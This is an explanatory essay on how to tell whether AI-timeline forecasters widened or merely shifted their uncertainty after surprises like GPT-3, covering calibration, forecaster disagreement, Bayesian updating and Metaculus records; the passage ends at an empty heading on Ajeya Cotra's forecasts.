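# Did AI forecasters widen their uncertainty after being surprised by capability progress?

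## How to tell a wider forecast from a shifted one

Forecasters have revised their predictions about AI a great deal since 2020. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces these changes. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the central estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at or above human level across most cognitive tasks) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). The median in a similar survey in 2023 was 2047.

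These figures show where forecasters centre their expectations, but not whether they also became less certain. A forecaster surprised by events can move the central estimate, spread probability more widely around it, or do both. One who only moves the estimate keeps a margin for error that has just proved too small, so the next result can fall outside it just as easily. The spread also matters for planning, because an agency given a central estimate of 2033 should prepare differently if half the probability lies between 2031 and 2036 than if that half stretches from 2028 to 2060.

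### Distributions, coverage and calibration

Suppose a forecaster predicts the best score any AI system will reach a year from now on a benchmark, a standard test marked out of 100. Her forecast is a probability distribution over the possible scores. Its median is 40, so she thinks a result above 40 is as likely as one below. Her 25th percentile (the lower quartile) is 35 and her 75th (the upper quartile) is 45, so her quartile range is 10 points. If the distribution is normal (bell-shaped), she also gives a 90% chance to a score between 28 and 52.

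At the end of the year, the best system scores 60. The forecaster had given about a 1 in 290 chance to a score at least that high, which puts the outcome at the 99.7th percentile of her distribution. The percentile measures how surprising the outcome was, because the closer it is to 0 or 100, the less probability she had given to a result that extreme.

For the following year she raises the median to 65. If she keeps the quartile range at 10 points, her 90% interval runs from 53 to 77, and a score of 85 would surprise her exactly as much as the last result did. If she doubles the range to 20 points, the interval runs from 41 to 89, and 85 falls at the 91st percentile, which is high but unremarkable.

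Widening a forecast lowers the probability density it gives to outcomes near its center. The narrow forecast puts twice as much density on a score of 65 as the wide one does, but the wide one puts more than seven times as much on 85. Under the scoring rule in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast on a continuous quantity earns the natural logarithm of its density at the outcome. The narrow forecast would therefore earn about 0.7 more than the wide one at 65 and about 2.0 less at 85. (Metaculus also adds a thin uniform layer to every distribution, which keeps losses from becoming extreme.) The rule is "proper", meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating what she believes, with neither more nor less width than she thinks right.

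One bad miss is weak evidence that a forecaster's intervals are too narrow, since even good 90% intervals should miss one time in ten. The test is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated probability over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if outcomes occur as often as the stated probabilities imply, and overprecise if the intervals are too narrow for their stated probability. Overprecision can be severe. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns from company executives over ten years, and the executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

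A wider forecast is not always better. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) separates calibration, which depends on both forecasts and outcomes, from sharpness, which depends only on how narrow the forecasts are. It argues that forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. In one of its simulations, a weather expert knows the current state of the atmosphere and gives a forecast with a variance of 1 each day, while a second forecaster ignores the day's conditions and always gives the long-run average with a variance of 2. Over 10,000 trials, the outcomes spread evenly across the percentiles of both forecasts, so both are calibrated in this sense, but the expert's is more useful. A forecaster who learns something real from a surprise may therefore have good reason to narrow their forecast, and a change in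 width can be judged good or bad only from later outcomes.

Forecasters can also widen their intervals without widening them enough. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues) found that chief financial officers widened their intervals considerably after a return fell outside them, yet the intervals stayed too narrow. Forecasters don't always widen both ends equally, either. *Managerial Recalibrations* (Boutros, Graham and Harvey) found that when a return fell below the interval, chief financial officers tended to lower the bottom of their next interval and leave the top where it was. That revision both widens the interval and shifts it down, and detecting it requires a record of both ends.

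### Three quantities that go by the name of uncertainty

The example above shows the width of one person's forecast. Economists who study forecasts distinguish this uncertainty from disagreement, which is the spread between different people's central estimates. *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, by Binder, McElroy and Sheng, makes this distinction in data from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, and defines uncertainty as the variance of one person's distribution. Ten forecasters can each be nearly certain of a different date, or they can all name the same date with no confidence in it.

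Writers on AI often confuse disagreement among forecasters with uncertainty. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. Sarma and colleagues cite this gap as a reflection of forecast uncertainty, but it measures how much the experts disagreed with each other.

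*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* decomposes the uncertainty of an aggregate forecast into the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future shocks that will affect all of them alike. Using disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty therefore leaves out the shocks. How much that matters depends on how stable the environment is and how far ahead people are forecasting. AGI forecasts extend years or decades ahead in a field with frequent shocks, so the missing part is probably large.

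A combined forecast has a width of its own, and it mixes the other two. The commonest way to combine distributions is to average them, which statisticians call a linear pool. If forecaster *i* has weight *wᵢ*, mean *mᵢ* and variance *vᵢ*, and the pool has mean *m*, then

variance of the pool = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* + Σ *wᵢ*(*mᵢ* − *m*)²

The first sum is the average of the individual variances, and the second is the disagreement between forecasters. Suppose two forecasters with equal weight centre their AGI forecasts on 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The pool's variance is 25 + 100 = 125, a standard deviation of about 11 years. After a surprise, both centre their forecasts on 2040 and raise their standard deviations to 8 years. The pool's standard deviation is then 8 years, so the combined forecast has narrowed even though both forecasters became less certain.

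There is a dispute over whether the disagreement term belongs in the pool. *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* shows that if individual forecasters get their own variances right on average, the term worsens the pool's tendency to overstate uncertainty. A pool without the term did better in simulations and on inflation data. That argument is weaker for people as overprecise as the executives above, because disagreement may supply some of the width that each of them left out. Either way, a change in a pooled forecast's width is not evidence about any one forecaster until someone separates the average individual variance from the disagreement.

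### Years against relative width

Whether a date forecast has changed in width can depend on whether the width is measured in years or as a ratio. For example, a forecaster might place the lower quartile, median and upper quartile for AGI 20, 40 and 80 years away, then move them to 5, 10 and 20 years away after a surprise. The range between the quartiles falls from 60 years to 15, so the forecaster looks four times as certain. But the relative width, which is the time left until the upper quartile divided by the time left until the lower quartile, is 4 both before (80/20) and after (20/5). By that measure, the forecast has only shifted, with every date now four times nearer.

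The ratio and the width in years are both accurate, and they suit different purposes. If a forecaster is mostly unsure how fast progress is, learning that it runs four times faster divides the time until every forecast date by four but leaves the uncertainty about speed unchanged, so the ratio stays the same. Someone deciding when to build a power station or pass a law needs the width in years.

However, the range in years will look narrower for almost any forecaster who shortens timelines by a lot. If the median falls from 40 years to 10, the whole distribution cannot move 30 years earlier, because the lower quartile would land ten years in the past. Keeping the range at 60 years with a lower quartile of 5 would put the upper quartile at 65, making the forecast far more lopsided than before. A tally based only on years would therefore suggest that surprise makes forecasters more confident,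 almost regardless of what they thought.

Relative width can mislead when the lower quartile is close to the present, because small changes in that date then change it a lot. If the upper quartile is 5 years away, relative width is 5 when the lower quartile is a year away, 20 at three months and 60 at one month. It also rises as time passes, even if the forecast stays the same. Quartiles of January 2030 and January 2040 have a relative width of 2 at the start of 2020 and 6 at the start of 2028. AI forecasts already have this problem. On Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), the lower quartile was about five months away in July 2025. For forecasts that near, the dates themselves are a safer guide than relative width.

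Benchmark points have a similar problem. Most scores stop at 100, so a forecaster with a median of 95 has at most 5 points above it, and her quartile range must shrink as systems approach 100.

### What the records hold

Metaculus keeps the fullest records. Users answer a date question by using sliders to build a probability curve from up to five overlapping components. Metaculus displays the quartiles of that curve beside those of the community prediction, its combined forecast. In February 2025, the page for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) showed three quartile dates, the number of forecasters (1,499) and a 1.7% chance of an arrival after 2199, the end of the question's range. Surveys ask researchers either for the date by which an event will reach a given probability or for its probability by a given date. Individuals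 follow no set format. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and that the distribution had a long tail, but he did not quantify its width.

Such records are harder to compare over time than to read, partly because the forecasters change. The community prediction on a Metaculus date question is a weighted average of the users' distributions, so its width reflects disagreement between users as well as their individual uncertainty. Metaculus ranks the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the forecast at rank *n* a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. As a result, it takes roughly √*N* new or revised forecasts to substantially move the prediction on a question with *N* forecasters, or about 39 forecasts for 1,500 people. Community quartiles from different years may therefore mostly describe different groups of active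 users, and the width can change even if nobody changes their mind. Surveys have a similar problem, since the researchers who reply may be more optimistic about the field than those who do not.

Old forecasts can also stay active for years. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster renews it. This works well for a one-year question, but the general-AI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years. Under that default, a forecast from the opening week could remain active until 2038. The weights reduce the influence of these old forecasts but don't eliminate it.

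Differences in definition distort comparisons between forecasts more. In the 2023 survey, as Sarma and colleagues report, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the 2022 survey. Some forecasters have in mind the first system that shows a capability, others its wide use, and others its effect on the economy, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Forecasting platforms need checkable criteria, which narrow the target and probably make their dates earlier than those of surveys. Metaculus alone has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI, whose medians were about three years apart in snapshots from 2025. Anyone who compares an old forecast on one question with a new forecast on the other will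 see a shift even if no forecaster changed their estimate.

The most common gap in the data is that only a median is available. The survey medians of 2060 and 2047 don't show how wide the forecasts were. A single probability doesn't show width either. If a forecaster raises the chance of AGI by 2030 from 10% to 30%, the whole distribution may have moved earlier, or the median may have stayed put while the early tail grew fatter. Telling these apart requires at least two points on the distribution from both the earlier and the later forecast.

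### Why benchmark forecasts can be scored and AGI dates cannot

AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so nobody can check the calibration of those who forecast it, even with a complete record of their forecasts. Its arrival would provide only one outcome for each definition of AGI, while coverage is measured over many outcomes. Until then, each passing year tests only the earliest part of a forecast. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2026 has learned almost nothing about whether they placed the other 90% correctly. Older predictions about AI are no substitute because most were informal and vague. An analysis of 95 of them found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

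Benchmark forecasts make surprise measurable because they resolve on a known date, when anyone can check the percentile of the forecast at which the result fell. On MMLU, a typical benchmark that tests knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. But models often reach the ceiling on leading benchmarks within two years, which cuts short any series of forecasts on the same test. Results on different benchmarks also tend to jump together when a better model appears, so ten surprises in one year may be little more evidence than one.

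It is also unclear how well skill at these questions carries over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. There is no evidence yet on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the field matters more for forecasting AGI than the general forecasting skill of superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments that dealt mostly with geopolitics.

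## What a surprise should do to a probability distribution

Probability theory only partly supports the instinct to become less certain after a bad miss. Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence most likely. If a forecaster follows it, new evidence must reduce her uncertainty on average, although a particular result can increase it. Whether a given surprise should widen her forecast depends on what she believed beforehand about where errors come from.

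### Why uncertainty falls on average

Let *Y* be the quantity she is forecasting, such as next year's best score on a benchmark, and let *X* be evidence that will arrive before then. Her present forecast has mean *μ*. For each value *X* might take, she will hold a revised forecast with mean *m*(*X*) and variance *v*(*X*). The gap between the outcome and her present mean then splits in two:

*Y* − *μ* = (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) + (*m*(*X*) − *μ*)

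The first bracket is the error that will remain after she has seen the evidence, and the second is the revision that the evidence causes. Now square both sides and average over everything she thinks possible. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because her remaining error averages zero whatever *X* turned out to be. That leaves the law of total variance, where E stands for an average:

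Var(*Y*) = E[*v*(*X*)] + Var(*m*(*X*))

The same sum gave the variance of a pooled forecast, with forecasters in place of possible pieces of evidence. The last term, the variance of the revision to the mean, cannot be negative, so the revised variance cannot on average exceed the present one. The expected fall in variance equals that term, so a forecaster who expects the evidence to move her mean far must also expect it to leave her much more certain.

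The law limits only the average uncertainty after new evidence, so a particular result can still increase it. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, made this point when a reader asked whether the data from 2026 should reduce its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive. The group uses that name for the stage at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. It replied that "in expectation it should go down or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily go up. The group would probably be slightly more confident if timelines came out shorter or about the same, but might be less confident if they came out longer, because the probability would spread over more years in the right tail. It also expects computing power and human labour to grow more slowly in later years, which stretches the long forecasts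 further.

A made-up example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that the current trend will hold, which would put a milestone 4 years away with a standard deviation of 1 year. She gives a 25% chance that the trend will break, which would put it 12 years away with a standard deviation of 6. Her overall standard deviation is 4.7 years. Learning whether the trend holds will either reduce it to 1 year or raise it to 6, but on average her variance will fall from 21.75 to 9.75.

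The law applies to variance, but most AI forecasts are given as quartiles, and the average quartile range can rise. For example, a forecaster might give 80% to a score of 50 and 10% each to 40 and 60. Both her quartiles are 50, so her quartile range is zero. She expects a report that has a two-thirds chance of making her certain of 50 and a one-third chance of leaving her with 40% on 50 and 30% each on 40 and 60. In the second case her quartile range becomes 20 points, so it averages 6.7 points across the two cases, although the average variance has not changed. For anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving, its arrival date has no finite variance, so the law applies only to narrower questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035.

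### One surprising result and two forecasters

Two forecasters, Ann and Ben, are predicting how far each year's best result will land above or below a trend line. Both think each result is an unknown underlying mean plus random noise, and their estimates of that mean are centred on 0 with a variance of 1. Ann is certain that the noise has a variance of 1. Ben also expects 1 but is unsure. Both therefore give the first result a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, half from the unknown mean and half from the noise.

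The first result is *x*. Murphy (2007) derives the formulas that both of them need in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*. Ann gives equal weight to her prior and to the result, so her new estimate of the mean is *x*/2, and the variance of that estimate falls from 1 to 0.5. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives a variance of 1.5 for the next result. This variance does not depend on *x*, so Ann is equally certain about the next result however far the first one was from the trend.

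Ben starts from what statisticians call a normal-inverse-gamma prior, which covers the mean and the noise variance together. It has a parameter *κ* for how many observations his opinion of the mean is worth, here 1, and two parameters for the noise, *α* = 3 and *β* = 2. His expected noise variance is *β*/(*α* − 1) = 1. The result raises *κ* to 2, *α* to 3.5 and *β* to 2 + *x*²/4, so his expected noise variance becomes (2 + *x*²/4)/2.5. His remaining uncertainty about the mean adds half as much again. The variance he gives the next result is therefore

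1.5 × (2 + *x*²/4)/2.5 = 1.2 + 0.15*x*²

| First result *x* | New central estimate (both) | Ann's variance for the next result | Ben's variance for the next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 2.31 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Ben's forecast widens only if the result is more than about 2.31 from zero, which is 1.63 of his standard deviations. He gave that a 9% chance, so he expected to become more certain about 91% of the time. Before the result arrives, the expected value of *x*² is 2, so his expected revised variance is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, the same as Ann's. In this example, his quartile range changes in much the same way as his variance, rising from 1.66 to 2.28 when *x* is 4.

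After a result of 4, Ann and Ben both revise their central estimates from 0 to 2, so a record of those estimates alone would show no difference between them. But Ann has become more certain and Ben much less certain, and both have followed Bayes' rule. Ann treated the result as a rare draw from noise she understood, while Ben also took it as evidence that he had misjudged the noise.

How far Ben should widen his forecast depends on how confident he was in his estimate of the noise variance. If he had set *α* to 30 and *β* to 29, he would still have expected a noise variance of 1, but with much more confidence. The same result of 4 would then have lowered his forecast variance from 2 to 1.68, and only a result beyond 6.4 would have raised it. A surprise is a reason to widen when it casts doubt on the model that produced the forecast. A forecaster with a long, well-tested record of forecast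 errors can treat one large miss as bad luck. Few people forecasting AI have such a record, so Ben's first prior seems to suit them better.

### Surprises that choose between models

Forecasters are often unsure which of several models is right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to steady progress, in which a benchmark score rises by about 10 points a year, and a 10% chance to fast progress, in which it rises by about 20. If her forecast under each model has a standard deviation of 3 points, her combined forecast has a standard deviation of 4.2.

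If the score rises by 17 points, at the 91st percentile of her forecast, the two models become about equally probable. Her next forecast has a standard deviation of 5.8 because she no longer knows which model to believe. If the score rises by 22 points, at the 97th percentile, fast progress becomes more than 99% probable and the standard deviation falls to 3.1. The larger surprise leaves her more certain because it leaves little doubt about which model is right. Only gains between about 15 and 19 points would widen her forecast, and she gave those a 7% chance.

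*A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance* (2024) uses the law of total variance to split the variance of a prediction into terms of this kind, so an analyst can see which contributes most to the width of an interval. In this example, one term is the noise within each model and the other is the distance between the models, and the surprise changes only the distance.

Analysts often make the mistake of leaving out the second term. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues warn in *Bayesian model averaging* that analysts typically select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes them overconfident. Averaging over models corrects this, but only for the models on the list. If the score rose by 35 points, the forecaster above would put almost all her probability on fast progress and predict a rise of about 20 points for the following year, with a standard deviation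 of 3. She would be highly confident in a model that had just missed by five standard deviations, because the steady-progress model had fit the result even worse.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for both of her models being wrong. Suppose she had put 2% on a vague third model, centred on 15 points with a standard deviation of 15. That would have raised the standard deviation of her original forecast only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.7. But after a gain of 35 points, nearly all the probability would move to the vague model, and her next forecast would have a standard deviation of about 15. The 2% and the 15 are hard to choose, because the vague model is meant to cover possibilities she has no good theory of.

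### When the misses all fall on one side

A second miss adds information because a forecaster can compare its direction with the first. Suppose Ben, with his original prior, sees four results in a row, each 3 away from zero. If they alternate above and below, his central estimate ends back at 0 and his variance for the next result rises to 6. If all four are above, his central estimate rises to 2.4 and his variance ends at 1.68, lower than where it started. Alternating misses suggest more noise than he thought, while misses on one side suggest a bias, most of which he can remove by moving the forecast.

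His forecast widens at first. After the first result of +3, its variance rises from 2 to 2.55 because he can't yet tell bias from noise. The variance then falls to 2.22, 1.92 and 1.68 as the same miss recurs.

A forecaster who responded to those four results only by widening her distribution would do badly. Suppose she kept her median at 0 and raised her standard deviation to 3, the size of the typical miss. Her intervals would then contain most results, but half her probability would lie below zero, where there have been no results. If the next result were also +3, Ben's logarithmic score would be about 1.3 higher than hers.

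For AI forecasts, the bias is likely to be in a rate, such as points per year, and an error in a rate grows with the length of the forecast. A forecaster who expects 10 points a year when the true rate is 15 will be 5 points too low after one year and 25 too low after five. Correcting the rate removes the expected part of that error. But a few results don't determine the new rate exactly, and the effect of the remaining uncertainty also grows with the length of the forecast.

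Suppose the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and the corrected rate is uncertain by 3 points a year. Over five years, the noise alone gives a standard deviation of 11.2 points, because independent shocks partly cancel. An error in the rate accumulates each year, so including it raises the standard deviation to 18.7 points. Over one year, including it raises the standard deviation only from 5 to 5.8 points. So after a run of misses on the same side, the forecaster should correct the rate and also widen her interval, especially for forecasts many years ahead.

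If a forecaster's medians were right, four independent results would all land above them one time in sixteen. But a run of misses in the same direction is good evidence of bias only if the misses are independent, and results on different benchmarks often are not.

### Revisions should not be predictable

If a forecaster can see that her next revision will probably be upward, and by how much on average, she should make it now. A probability that obeys Bayes' rule therefore equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Writing *π* for the probability and *t* for the date,

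E[*π*ₜ₊₁ | what she knows at *t*] = *π*ₜ

The property still allows her to predict the direction of a revision. In a 2023 essay on AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. That probability has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99, so the expected change is zero.

Forecasts of dates often drift in this way. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already, and her median date is 10 years away. She should put a 93% chance on the next year passing without AGI. If it does, her median date moves a year later, and her probability of arrival by the original date falls from 50% to 46%. In the other 7% of cases, AGI arrives and that probability rises to 100%, so the average across both outcomes is still 50%. The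 martingale property holds for her probabilities and her mean date, but not for her median, which she can rightly expect to move later. If forecast dates keep moving earlier while AGI has not arrived, something else must explain it, because the passage of time alone moves them later.

Carlsmith uses the same property to argue that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will rise *x*-fold. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 should therefore see at most a 25% chance of ever raising that to 40%. This limit is hard to respect because people tend not to imagine how they would react to evidence they half expect. Carlsmith's example is a person who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart", and who would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model and at 10% otherwise. Their present probability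 should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, but if they assume before the release that a scary smart model would raise it to only 20%, they will say 18%. They then have to revise from 18% to 50% when the model is released, even though it was as good as they expected.

A forecaster can apply the same exercise to timelines by asking how likely the next model is to beat the trend and what she would believe if it did. None of this justifies staying close to an old forecast that now looks wrong. In that case, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and changing the forecast.

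### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Outsiders can also check a forecaster's revisions without knowing what evidence she saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no forecast by its variance, *π*(1 − *π*), and its movement by the sum of its squared changes. For one revision, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty works out as

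(2*π*ₜ − 1)(*π*ₜ − *π*ₜ₊₁)

The first factor is already fixed when the probability is revised, and the second averages zero if the probability is a martingale. Average movement must therefore equal the average fall in uncertainty, which is the law of total variance again. Their simplest example is the chance of getting two heads from two coins. It starts at 25%, so its uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a total movement of 5/16 either way. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0 at once, a movement of 1/16. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

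People whose beliefs move too much for what they learn are overreacting to new evidence or forgetting old evidence, while those whose beliefs move too little are underreacting or reading new evidence as support for what they already thought. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half.

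The test extends to forecasts of a quantity, where the expected squared movement of the mean must equal the expected fall in variance. Suppose a forecaster's mean date for AGI moves from 2060 to 2047, a squared movement of 169. If her standard deviation was 30 years, her variance was 900 and the revision is unremarkable. If it was 5 years, her variance was 25, and movement that large should happen at most 15% of the time. The test requires the variance because, as Augenblick and Rabin prove, any sequence of means, however erratic, could be likely for a rational forecaster with some set of possible outcomes. Records that hold only central dates therefore cannot show that anyone revised irrationally.

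Even with full records, one forecast's history proves little. If a forecast starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known, Bayes' rule gives at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the same 5% limit holds for movement above 2.07, and their numerical work suggests it holds above about 1.31. To reach even 1.31, a forecast would have to make more than five full swings between 25% and 75%. Too little movement is even harder to detect. A politician who will lose if he makes a single gaffe becomes slightly more likely to win each day he avoids one. If he wins, the forecast's total movement is close to zero, although every revision was correct.

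The test becomes much stronger with many forecast histories, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend it when total movement is at least 3. A rise from 10% to 40% in someone's probability of AGI by a given date adds only 0.09, so reaching 3 takes more than thirty such revisions. Those revisions would also have to be reasonably independent, but AGI forecasters all react to the same news about the same event. A platform's combined forecast can't replace individual histories, because the people contributing to it change.

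The test also misses some of the errors that matter most here. A forecaster who ignored a major result would pass, because her revisions would match those of someone who had never heard of it. The test is also poor at detecting steady drift in one direction. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who began at 60% where 50% was right, their test detected the error in only 6% of samples of 100 histories, about the rate of false alarms. Checking whether the average revision was zero detected it in 52%. That simpler check is better for forecasters who may have been revising their AI timelines in one direction for years.

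Opposite errors can also cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). An AI forecaster who did both would revise her forecast too much after minor announcements and too little after a breakthrough, but the total size of her revisions could look about right.

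## GPT-3 and the first revised timelines, 2018 to 2022

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. GPT-2, from the year before, had 1.5 billion and almost the same design. Both were trained only to predict the next word of a text, but GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Given a few English sentences with their French translations, for instance, it would translate the next sentence. Earlier systems had usually needed separate training for each task.

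GPT-3 surprised people who had expected diminishing returns from larger models or thought new abilities would require new designs. Their reactions appear in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One contributor, impressed by GPT-3, could imagine something like it giving nearly human-level answers within a few years, though not making long-term plans. Another thought that many people had revised their views too much in response to GPT-3 and that current methods still lacked key insights.

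Some people had anticipated progress like GPT-3's. A contributor to *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* recalls dinner parties in late 2018 or early 2019 where guests discussed what would follow if text prediction scaled to AGI. Such recollections don't include probabilities, so we can't tell at what percentile of earlier forecasts GPT-3 fell. Metaculus users did give a probability for an earlier surprise. Before the news that DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, they gave a 30% chance that a program would do so, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

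### Individual forecasts in August 2020

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, provides the clearest case of a forecast that widened. In 2015 Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) moved the 10% date to 2035 and the 50% date to 2045 but left the 90% date at 2070. The middle 80% of the forecast therefore grew from 25 years to 35. The time left until the 90% date, divided by the time left until the 10% date, rose from 1.8 to 3.3. If Irpan had kept the same dates, this ratio would have risen only to 2.0 over the five years.

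The old forecast was probably too narrow to begin with. It put 40% of the probability into the five years from 2045 to 2050, which is hard to justify for an event three decades away. Irpan attributed the change to improvements in tools, computing power and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. GPT-3 fits that list, but so do many other results from the five years between the two forecasts.

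Readers who plotted Irpan's dates as a curve proposed that others do the same, which led to the LessWrong thread. Its organisers pooled the forecasts, weighting each by the votes it received. The pooled forecast had a median of June 2047, with about a 30% chance of AGI by 2036 and about 20% left for dates after 2100. About half the probability lay between 2036 and 2100, though some of that spread came from disagreement between contributors.

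The thread has no matching forecasts from before GPT-3, but it shows how easily such numbers change. One contributor first gave a 10% chance that current methods would lead to AGI quickly. The same person revised the forecast after criticism, a plotting mistake and more thought, not because of a new AI result. The revised version gave 20% to AGI within 15 years, 55% to the period from 2035 to 2070, 10% to the rest of the century and 15% to later dates or none. Its lower and upper quartiles are about 2038 and 2070.

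The width of another contributor's forecast depended on whether current methods would scale to AGI. The contributor started from a rule of thumb that something has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. AI research began in 1956, so in 2020 the rule gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2041, 50% by 2084 and 75% by 2212. If current methods did scale, the contributor's middle 50% ran only from 2028 to 2045. A result like GPT-3 can lead someone who combines two such models to give more weight to the narrower one, which makes the combined forecast both earlier and narrower.

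Some people changed their minds only when they heard the argument for scaling. One contributor put 52% on AGI never arriving and 26% on dates after 2100, saying they had "wide priors" and hadn't updated much. In March 2022, almost two years after GPT-3's release, the same person added that someone had talked to them for many hours about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained on more data will keep gaining abilities. They now saw a path to AGI by 2040, but gave no new probabilities.

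### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus opened its question on "weakly general" AI on 18 January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the wording. A single system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a chatbot from a person;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
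- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten past exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees in the game. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

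The author also set out to make forecasts narrower, complaining of a "stunning diversity of opinion" and citing a survey whose pooled quartiles ran from 2040 to well past 2100. The author says it would be nice to tighten such intervals considerably.

Metaculus opened the question on "general" AI on 23 August 2020. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records its much harder criteria in a copy from March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges ask deliberately difficult questions and participants can send text, images and audio, and it must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It also needs an average of 90% on MMLU, the 57-subject knowledge test, and a high score on another test. The paper that introduced MMLU appeared in September 2020, so Metaculus must have amended the wording after the question opened, and the earliest forecasters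 were answering a somewhat different question.

For the weakly general question, only medians are available from before GPT-3. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts the median at about 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people had made forecasts. By August 2020 it had fallen to about 2032. The earliest quartiles in contemporary posts are from February 2021, when Astral Codex Ten reported a lower quartile of 2029, a median of 2036 and an upper quartile of 2059, which gives a quartile range of 30 years and a relative width of about 4.8. The same forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival within a few years and a 10% chance of a wait of more than a century. Without quartiles from early 2020, we cannot tell whether the 30-year range was wider or narrower than before.

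The drop in the median from 2050 to 2032 fits the timing of GPT-3, but the early median was easy to move. By the rule that √*N* new forecasts can substantially move a prediction made by *N* people, about five would have been enough. The median then climbed back to about 2047 by October 2021. A median drifts later as time passes without AGI, but not by 15 years in 14 months. One forecaster guessed that it rose because GPT-4 had not been announced, and new users with longer timelines could also have raised it. GPT-3 probably contributed to the fall, but the published figures do not distinguish forecasters who changed their minds from those who joined later.

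The question on general AI opened three months after GPT-3, so it cannot show a reaction to the model. Its median also moved to a later date during 2021. The RAND review gives only a central date for the 2020 AGI forecast, about 2070, and contemporary posts include no quartiles from the question's first year.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of 2020 and 2022

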